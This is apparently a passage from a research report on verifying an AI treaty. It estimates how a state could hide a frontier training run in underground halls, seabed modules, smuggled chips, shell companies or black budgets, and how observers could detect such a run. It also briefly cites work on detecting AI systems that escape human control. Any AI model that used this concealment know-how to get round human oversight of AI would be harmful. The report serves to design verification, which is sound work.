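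This floor depends on heat, so it stays at roughly the same number of megawatts while the amount of computing that fits below it grows. At the ratio Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW of IT power would run about 23,000 H100e. With 8-bit numbers and the utilisation in the worked example, that would be enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in ten or eleven months. A treaty limit fixed in FLOP would not rise as computing per megawatt increased.

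### False alarms in a wide search

A method that works on known data centres can still fail as a search tool, because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber them. If a country has a million candidate buildings, including ten undeclared data centres, a classifier that recognises all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 10,000 false leads. Only about one flagged building in a thousand would be a data centre.

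Computing time is unlikely to be the bottleneck. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a paper on a worldwide satellite survey of solar and wind installations, cites an earlier search for solar plants that processed 550 terabytes of images. That search used a million CPU hours and 20,000 GPU hours. A hundred GPUs could do the GPU work in little more than a week. Both surveys required software trained on a wide variety of landscapes, and removing false positives remained a serious task.

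Human checking is harder to scale. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 leads, this would take 2,500 hours, or somewhat more than a year for one person. An intelligence agency could manage that, but it could not inspect 10,000 buildings on the ground, so analysts would first have to reduce the list to a few dozen. A second test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, such as a check of power records, would leave about 100 leads, but only if its errors were unrelated to the classifier's. They would often be related. For example, a bitcoin mine has the same kind of cooling, substation and flat electrical load as an AI data centre, so both tests would flag it.

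Most ordinary buildings have stood for years, so analysts could also start with places where large cooling equipment or a substation has recently appeared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, with inspections of suspect sites. Aircraft give a closer view and can photograph buildings from the side, but unlike satellites, they need a state's permission to enter its airspace.

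### Underground halls

Building underground hides the halls, but the operator still has to get rid of the heat. To remove 245 MW with air that warms by 20 °C, fans would have to move about 10,000 cubic metres a second. At an air speed of 10 metres a second, that would take 1,000 square metres of openings, or 13 shafts each 10 metres wide. Water that warms by 10 °C would have to flow at about six cubic metres a second, as much as a small river. The heat would also come out at a few points instead of across a campus, which should make the outlets easier to find in a sharp thermal image.

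Excavation also leaves evidence. Clymer's figure is 2,000 square metres for 10 MW. If the space needed grows in proportion to power, the worked example would need about 49,000 square metres. With 8-metre ceilings, that means digging out nearly 400,000 cubic metres of rock, or about a million tonnes, not counting access tunnels. Removing it would take about 40,000 lorry trips at 25 tonnes a load. Denser racks would reduce the total, and building in a disused mine might avoid most of the digging.

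Both signatures are smaller at smaller sites. A 10 MW hall needs about 400 cubic metres of air a second, which is within the ventilation range of a large working mine, and a twenty-fifth of the excavation. Scher and Thiergart note that states already detect underground construction with geophysical sensing, which can include measurements of ground vibration and gravity. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment can suppress those signals too, and they do not estimate the smallest site that geophysical sensing would find. An underground project of a few megawatts beneath an active mine could plausibly escape detection by satellite. One of several hundred megawatts would need larger heat outlets than most mines have, though an observer who saw them would still have to work out what produced the heat.

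### Underwater modules

Seawater would cool an underwater data center without chillers or cooling towers, the clue that satellite analysts rely on most. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed and who would notice.

Existing underwater data centres are far smaller than a cluster of 100,000 H100e, which would draw 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft kept a module with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW, and its servers failed at about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft has since ended the programme. Highlander, a Chinese company, operates modules off Hainan and a partly submerged 2.3 MW facility near Shanghai. At 2 MW per pod, which is more than any independently verified underwater module, the cluster would need 75 to 100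 pods over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

Teague and colleagues find power and cooling manageable, since submarine cables already carry a gigawatt. Maintenance is the main difficulty. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Not every interruption needs a technician, but common faults in the optical links do, because someone has to unplug, clean or replace a part. A state could install many spare chips and links instead, but this would take a lot of money and time.

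Whether a thermal satellite could see such a cluster depends on how much water dilutes the heat:

temperature rise = heat / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 MW of heat would warm the surrounding water by no more than 0.3 °C if the heat mixes through 10 metres of depth and the current moves at 0.17 metres a second. That rise is within the natural variation of the sea surface, and most open coastal water moves faster. In a calm lake or inlet the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which an observer might detect. Satellites have followed the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 kilometres, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and discharges at the surface. SatVu's camera is sharper, but its images would not be conclusive, because the camera lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to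 correct sea temperatures for water vapour in the air.

Sound offers a slightly better chance of detection. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of their power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening buoy could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so a foreign state would probably have to place its sensors inside them. The sensors would also pick up ships, wind farms and pumping stations at the same frequency. The long-range American network built to track submarines relies on a sound channel in deep water, so it would be of little use near the shore. To confirm what was on the seabed, the observer would need something like a small underwater vehicle with sonar, which a treaty would have to permit.

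Cameras and radar cannot see a working module 35 metres down, so the best chance to detect one is before or between periods of operation. The nearest existing skill to making such pressure hulls is building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can design and build. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle power cables of the required size. Most carry radio transponders, and satellite radar can help identify a ship that has switched its transponder off. Repairs would bring ships back to the same spot. However, if the state laid the cable before monitoring began, or passed it off as part of a wind farm, the observer would lose the clearest signal.

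Teague and colleagues judge that a cluster would be much harder to hide on the seabed than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines and deliveries attract no attention. Computers in orbit would be even harder to conceal, because other states track launches and a cluster the size of the worked example would need about 20 hectares of panels to radiate its heat into space.

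## Chip purchases, equipment orders and money

A sponsor has to get AI chips, and very few factories can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration would let inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. They also judge that nobody can currently build a covert factory for frontier chips.

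No government runs such a system yet, so an observer depends on the records that companies keep for their own purposes.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Number of chips made and packaged | TSMC, chip designer | The totals are trade secrets |
| Sale to a server maker | Invoices, revenue, chip type | Chip designer | The buyer is often not the user |
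| Sale of the server | Serial numbers, customer's name | Server maker, reseller | The customer may be a front |
| Export | Customs declaration, licence | Customs and licensing authorities | The declaration may be false |
| Installation | Asset register, loan documents | Owner, auditor, lender | Owners seldom publish locations |
| Resale | Invoice, if there is one | Broker, new owner | The chip designer may not hear of it |
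| Service | Repair requests, software support | Chip designer, server maker | The owner can do without it |

Service records matter more for a large cluster, which has faults many times a day. An Nvidia spokesman told Maruccia (*Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*) that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. That makes smuggled chips less useful, but it also means their owners have no reason to contact Nvidia and reveal themselves.

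### Counting by subtraction

Chip accounting works like a stock check in a warehouse:

untraced chips = chips produced − chips traced to known owners

Production totals are secret, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from sales. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI hardware, estimates how much came from each model of chip, and divides by that model's price. It then assigns the chips to owners. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For SpaceXAI, it estimates the number of chips from the capacity of the company's two large data centres.

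By this method, companies had bought about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies and 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller cloud companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. (They write of "chips", but the figures are in H100e.)

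A million H100e is about seven times the worked example, so even this bound would allow a very large secret project. The bound is also uncertain, because it comes from subtracting one large estimate from another. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Google's own chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and that range of 1.4 million is wider than the whole unaccounted million.

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use also makes chips harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes this delay is three months, so it estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025. An observer who compared sales with working data centres would find about four million H100e missing because of the delay alone.

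The stock has grown since then. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of newer Epoch AI figures, reports that the 8-bit computing capacity of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If growth was steady, the total reached about 33 million H100e by mid-2026. The breakdown by owner dates from the end of 2025, but if unnamed owners still held a sixth of the total, they had about 5.5 million H100e by mid-2026. The number of chips that could be hidden therefore grows with the industry unless tracing improves.

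### Owners and locations

Even a complete list of chip owners would not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power to five American companies, and about a quarter to Google alone. These companies have data centres in many countries and don't publish which chips are in which building. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about half went to the Stargate site at Abilene. The other half, which went elsewhere, would be much more than enough for the worked example.

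A chip's legal owner may be a joint venture or an investment vehicle. For simplicity, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns such chips to the technology company involved. It leaves out companies that rent chips, including Chinese companies, which can legally rent American chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

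### Smuggling as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have still obtained many. This smuggling is the best available test of whether chips can be bought secretly, because a powerful government has been trying to stop it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and more than four times the amount in the worked example.

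In one of its two estimates of the computing power diverted to China, Epoch AI started with the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected diversions, giving a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

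Epoch AI also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Newspapers had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that each seller generally moves between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that around four-fifths of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then combined the distributions from its two estimates to get its final range.

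Most of the uncertainty in the count from known diversions comes from the share that investigators detect. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 in a footnote. It based the guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is not a measurement of chip smuggling. The black-market count is a useful check because it does not need that kind of detection rate, but its range is also wide, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

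Earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, overlap with Epoch AI's. The overlap provides less support than three independent studies would, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the think tank's work.

### The two largest cases

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100e. In one, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found only about 86,000. Epoch AI, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e. The gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The US Justice Department is investigating, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*. Megaspeed says it is compliant and has hired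 outside lawyers to look into the allegations.

The other case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 on the men's instructions, and that at least $510 million worth went to China (WTOP News, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates the full order at about 141,000 H100 equivalents and assumes that at least half of it was diverted.

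The size of the orders was a clue, because according to the indictment the buyer could not store or use so many servers. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. The indictment also alleges that the men deceived company and government inspectors, so a record of a passed inspection is weak evidence that the chips are where they should be.

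AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported the contractor's guilty plea in October. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the sales manager is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. Other governments are also examining the trade. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, and Singapore is investigating possible false declarations, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

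One to two years passed between the alleged orders and the charges. Small schemes can last as long. A company in Tampa, Florida, that called itself a real estate firm exported 400 older Nvidia chips, or 126 H100e. The operation began in 2023, according to Maruccia. Prosecutors brought charges in November 2025. A 100-day training run could finish well within either period. Catching a smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, which helps an observer count chips but comes too late to prevent their use.

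### How far the test carries over

Smuggling on this scale does not prove that anyone has assembled a large secret cluster. Much of the trade seems to be in small lots. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times reported that a large reseller had sold almost $400 million worth of chips in three months of 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's data for that period, this would be about 18,000 H100e, an eighth of the amount in the worked example. The reseller may also have had many customers.

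The smugglers could also advertise inside China, where selling the restricted chips is not illegal, and had to hide only from the American authorities. A treaty violator might lack this advantage, because an open market would be hard to sustain if both governments enforced the same rules. But a state buying for its own secret project would not need to advertise, and Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists are less likely to find purchases that end users arrange themselves.

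New rules may also make the past a poor guide. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Licence applications would give officials a record of many sales that previously needed no permission. The exemption could still leave a gap, because a CBS News investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

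### Other equipment

Besides chips, the large cluster in the worked example would need thousands of network switches, around 190 air-cooled chillers of one megawatt each, and transformers for 245 MW, plus spares. Large transformers and chillers are usually made to order, so manufacturers' order records could reveal a planned site early, but factories and hospitals buy the same equipment.

Orders for networking equipment are more informative than chip purchases. Someone who resells chips in small lots has little use for the fast switches and optical links that join thousands of processors into one machine, so a big order suggests that the buyer is building a cluster. However, the order does not show whether the cluster is secret or commercial, and low-communication training would reduce the need for fast links between sites.

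A state that wanted to make its own AI chips would need high-bandwidth memory in bulk. A data-centre operator doesn't order this memory separately, because the chips it buys already have it attached. Each H100 carries five stacks, so 145,000 chips would take about 725,000. An unexplained purchase of that size from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would be a strong sign of a hidden chip programme, but a state whose own companies made the memory would not have to order it from abroad.

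### What the project would cost

Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 to $40,000 or more per chip in its analysis of 2025 purchases. At that price, 145,000 H100s would cost between $4.4 billion and $5.8 billion. Newer chips would provide the same computing capacity for less. Nvidia's GB200 systems typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, including networking, and each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s. About 58,000 of them would therefore be enough, at a total of less than $2.9 billion. The Super Micro orders cost a similar amount for similar capacity. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to as much as $5.8 billion.

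| Way of obtaining the computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Buy 145,000 H100s | $4.4–5.8 billion |
| Buy 58,000 GB200 chips, with networking | Up to $2.9 billion |
| Buy the same GB200 chips on the black market | Up to $4.4–5.8 billion |
| Rent 145,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour | $0.7 billion |

The purchase prices leave out the building, cooling and grid connection, which would probably add billions for a new site. Electricity for the run itself would add only about $41 million, for 590 GWh at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting is by far the cheapest way to do a single run, but the cloud company would hold records of the customer and the chips.

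### Company accounts and lenders

The larger the company, the harder it would be for investors to spot a secret purchase of $5 billion. In 2025, capital expenditure was about $110 billion at Microsoft, about $90 billion at Google and $72 billion at Meta. None of them reports how much of that went on AI chips, so an extra $5 billion would be hard to see in their published accounts, though an internal auditor could find the invoices. Rented computing could be just as hard to spot at a large AI developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, so a $0.7 billion run would be 1.4 per cent of it.

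A company that does little except rent out chips has less room to hide a secret training run. CoreWeave, the largest of these specialists, publishes its power capacity and has disclosed how many chips it operates. Epoch AI used its chip estimates and typical rental prices to predict that the company's 2025 revenue would be $4.93 billion, and the actual figure was $5.1 billion. At the same prices, and with chips rented 80 per cent of the time, withdrawing 145,000 H100s for 100 days would have cost CoreWeave about $560 million, or 11 per cent of its revenue. An analyst might notice a shortfall of that size, but there would be no shortfall if the secret user paid normal rent.

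Some AI companies use their chips as security for loans, which gives lenders good reason to check that the chips exist and where they are. A rich company can avoid those checks by paying with its own cash, but a smaller company would struggle to raise several billion dollars without telling a lender or investor what it was for.

### Banks and shell companies

Banks in most countries have to report suspicious payments to the government. Payments feature in several smuggling cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the Tampa company received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and that a Californian server company under investigation in another case had $176 million in wire payments. These transfers are useful evidence once investigators have a suspect, but they do not show that a bank reported them as suspicious.

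A shell company, which exists on paper but does little business, can hide who is really paying. It still has to move the money, and a bank can compare the payments with what the company claims to do. Prosecutors said the Tampa firm had not completed any property deals. In another case, involving $160 million worth of chips that were exported or nearly exported, a US attorney described the buyer as a shell with virtually no assets.

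However, large payments by young companies are common in the AI industry, which makes suspicious ones harder for banks to spot. There are dozens of specialist cloud companies, and a new one may legitimately spend billions on chips soon after it is founded. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware in its first three years. A bank that flagged every such customer would mostly report lawful businesses, so it would need information from chip sellers or inspectors to know which ones to report. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include financial intelligence.

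### State budgets

A government can avoid most of these checks. It can pay for a secret project from a black budget, which is spending it does not itemise in public, and it can tell its own banks not to ask questions. The United States publishes only total figures for its intelligence spending, which has been around $100 billion a year. A $5 billion project would be about 5 per cent of one year's total, or less each year if the government spread the cost over several years. A legislature's budget committee might have the right to see the item, but a foreign observer would not.

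If a government buys foreign chips, the seller has a record of the payment. A $5 billion purchase would have been about 7 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales at the end of 2025, too little to identify from the published total but easy to find in a list of customers. A foreign government with authority over the seller could demand that list and check what each large buyer had done with its chips.

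A state with its own chip industry can keep both the sale and the payment within its borders. China is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in the year to April 2026 as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, without identifying individual buyers.

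## Staff, insiders and leaks

A state that pays from a secret budget and makes its own chips can keep most of the paperwork from foreigners, but it still needs people to build the site, run it and train the model. Any of them could reveal the project, by accident or on purpose. The risk depends more on how many of them know something an observer could use than on how many work on the project.

### What each group knows

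*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the employees who would have information about different kinds of violation. For an undeclared site, they include researchers, officials, construction crews, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments.

| Group | What its members know | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Location, floor area, size of the power and cooling equipment | Thousands at the peak |
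| Site operators | Type and number of chips, when they run, how often they fail | Hundreds |
| Suppliers | What the buyer ordered, and the name and address it gave | A few people at each of many companies |
| Researchers and engineers | The model, its code and its test results | Roughly 300 to 1,250, from published lists |
| Managers and officials | The purpose of the project and the decision to hide it | Probably dozens |

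Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin had needed more than 3,000 construction workers at the peak, and that the site would start with about 500 permanent staff. A 245 MW site might need somewhat fewer of both.

The range for researchers is based on how many people developers credit in their technical reports. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, 85 of them as core contributors. Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, and the GPT-4 figure excludes staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

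AI laboratories now employ far more people than those lists name. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to the stock-market filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relays a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify. Many of these employees sell products or support customers. A covert project has no customers, so the several hundred names on a technical report are a better guide to the size of its research staff than a company's payroll.

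Who could expose the project depends on what the sponsor is hiding. If the site itself is secret, an electrician who has no idea what the building is for can still reveal that it exists, and an analyst with satellite images might work out its purpose. If the site is known and only the training run is secret, far fewer people could expose it, because the builders and most suppliers have nothing unusual to report. Only the researchers, the managers and some of the staff who run the computers would know about the run. Spreading it over many smaller sites would involve more people, since each site needs its own operators.

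### How a secret gets out

Loyal staff can also expose a project through carelessness. A technician might name an employer and a town on a professional networking site, or a contractor might advertise for liquid-cooling specialists in a place with no known data centre. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, notes that job advertisements and professional networks show when companies change their safety staff. An observer could search the same sources for unexplained hiring. A disciplined sponsor can ban such posts, but it must also enforce the ban among subcontractors.

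Some people would report a secret project out of conscience. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives a reason specific to AI: people working on a secret project may fear what they are building. The draft protects whistleblowers for that reason, and its drafters also expect governments to keep gathering their own intelligence.

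A foreign intelligence service can also recruit an insider. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes spy agencies with more than 1,000 staff working on such operations, and says they could recruit at every level of a project. A cleaner or an accountant can confirm that a site exists, but probably not what the model can do. The recruiting government may keep the discovery secret to protect its source, as a government with spies in the Manhattan Project had good reason to do.

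A defector can give investigators a first-hand account and answer their questions for months, as defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme did. But defectors choose when to defect, which may be after the training run has finished.

### Experts who disappear

Changes in researchers' public activity can reveal a secret project even if nobody leaks it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that their work had become secret. Today, an observer could look for AI researchers who stop publishing, miss their usual conferences or leave a job without taking another. Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring where researchers work as one way to locate hidden computing.

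This kind of tracking is possible because the relevant group is fairly small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands of people as a reasonable estimate. The leading companies have only thousands of technical staff, while including every software engineer would bring the count to tens of millions.

Researchers' silence is less informative than it was in 1942, because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves. Suppose an intelligence service follows 30,000 researchers, of whom 5 per cent, or 1,500, drop out of public view each year because they join a secretive company, change careers or have children. A covert project that recruited 300 would raise the number to 1,800, which might look like ordinary variation. The service would have a better chance of detecting the project if the missing people shared a speciality and a former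 employer, or had all moved to the same region.

People with rarer skills are easier to track. A sponsor that had to defeat monitoring devices built into its chips would probably need hardware security experts. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in that field, and another estimated that Europe had 200 or more. An inspectorate could keep in touch with most of them individually. Those estimates date from 2024, and each is one person's judgement.

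Staff may be almost the only evidence of small experiments. According to an analysis cited by Scher, developers produced about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. No method of searching for data centres would find so few chips. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more computing power to test them.

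### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. Applied to a covert project, it gives:

chance of exposure by time t = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, p is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, and t is the time in years. A single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to end the secret. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person does. Grimes treats that as a steady yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts it into the chance that the secret is exposed within t years.

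Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person involved exposes a secret in a given year, from three American scandals. He assumed that each scandal had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it came out.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
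| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

A covert project's research team would number roughly 500 people. If the site operators and builders also understood what they were working on, about 5,000 people would know about the project.

| People who know | Period | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
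|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 days | 0.06% | 3% |
| 500 | Three years | 0.6% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100 days | 0.6% | 18% |
| 5,000 | Three years | 6% | 88% |

For a secret kept by 5,000 people for three years, the model's results range from fairly safe to nearly hopeless. The highest value of p is 60 times the lowest, mostly because of how Grimes counted people. For PRISM he used the entire staff of the NSA, although he thought far fewer knew about the programme. If 3,000 people knew, the PRISM estimate of p would be ten times as high. He chose large counts to be generous to the conspirators.

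The choice of cases pushes p, the estimated rate at which people leak, upward, because all three secrets came out and a secret that held could not have been in the sample. Grimes concedes that this may make p too high but expects his generous counts, which push p down, to outweigh it. Nobody has the data to check. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the low estimate of p, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak. All the cases also come from one country with a free press, and p could be lower where a leaker's family might suffer.

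The formula also caps the predicted chance of exposure in the first year at 63 per cent, however many people know, because the expression in brackets can never exceed 1. If people leaked independently at a constant rate, the chance that nobody leaked in t years would be (1 − p)^(Nt). Calculating the chance of exposure from this expression would raise the 88 per cent in the table to 97 per cent and change the other three-year figures by less than two percentage points.

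The assumption that people leak independently is a bigger problem, because colleagues hear the same news, answer to the same managers and influence one another. As an extreme case, suppose that 5,000 people work in 50 teams, and that the members of each team either all leak or all stay silent. The project then faces 50 independent risks instead of 5,000, and the chance of exposure over three years at the highest p falls from 88 per cent to under 4 per cent. Real workplaces lie between these two cases. A shared shock, such as an accident or a round of dismissals, could also make many people more likely to talk at once, but p in the table is constant from year to year.

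Speaking up does not always expose a secret. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist in the third case, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but the scandal became public only in 1998. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it was not exposed until 1972. An observer of AI projects would need ways to receive and check warnings.

A spy, however, can inform a foreign government without the public finding out. The three scandals don't show how often that happens. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders, so the percentages in the table estimate only public exposure by insiders. The chance that some government finds out could be much higher. Even a vague tip could narrow a satellite search to a single county.

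### Ways to encourage disclosure

Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing a ban on certain AI research. Eight target covert projects, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective of these. Governments could set up both quickly because neither needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart also judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective.

Some of the other measures have precedents, though not all are strong. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so. The CIA and NSA give all their staff polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators would pretend to run a secret project to find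 researchers willing to join one or chip owners willing to rent to one. World leaders could also announce that working on a covert project is a serious offence even under orders, which Scher considers more a deterrent than a means of detection.

A potential whistleblower needs a chance to talk without attracting suspicion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that every relevant employee visit the inspectors regularly, for the same length of time, so that the employer cannot tell who has reported something. During a visit, the employee could check the employer's declarations on a supervised computer without passing any code to the inspectors. Such regular visits by everyone would be impractical for a company such as TSMC, with around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose whom to see. They would also have to guard against impostors and missing staff, perhaps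 by comparing the people they meet with publication records and asking them technical questions.

Money can help insiders overcome their fear of reporting, but it also attracts false accusations. The paper therefore suggests paying only after an independent check confirms the report. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher recommends this scheme as a model and would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The scheme covers securities violations, so it would apply to a secret training run only if the company had also, for example, misled its investors.

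Stock options may give AI employees a financial reason to keep quiet if they expect a scandal to sink the share price. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98 billion more than their holders would have to pay to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK, though that total does not show how the options are distributed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids the developers it covers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. This protection covers only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an electrician or a supplier's sales clerk would have to rely on general employment law. The act also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

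These arrangements mostly help a government watch companies in its own territory. People on a classified American project can complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but telling a foreign government would usually be a crime. A state running a covert project could also refuse to let treaty inspectors meet its staff, though the refusal could itself breach the treaty. Foreign observers would then have to depend on defectors and spies.

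### Smaller teams and employee dissent

Sponsors can limit how many people know about a project by compartmentalising it, giving each person only the information their job requires. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full model's weights, the numbers set by training. The strictest security could therefore apply to small groups. This protects the model better than it hides the project, because an engineer who never sees the weights may still know that a large training run is under way.

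Strict security also makes hiring harder. Government background checks can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, which would complicate vetting for an American project. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a start-up instead.

AI systems that do research could shrink the team further. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures are Anthropic's own, from a document meant to attract investors, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's headcount, which was still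 growing quickly, does not show how few people could train a frontier model in secret, because a fast-growing business hires for many reasons.

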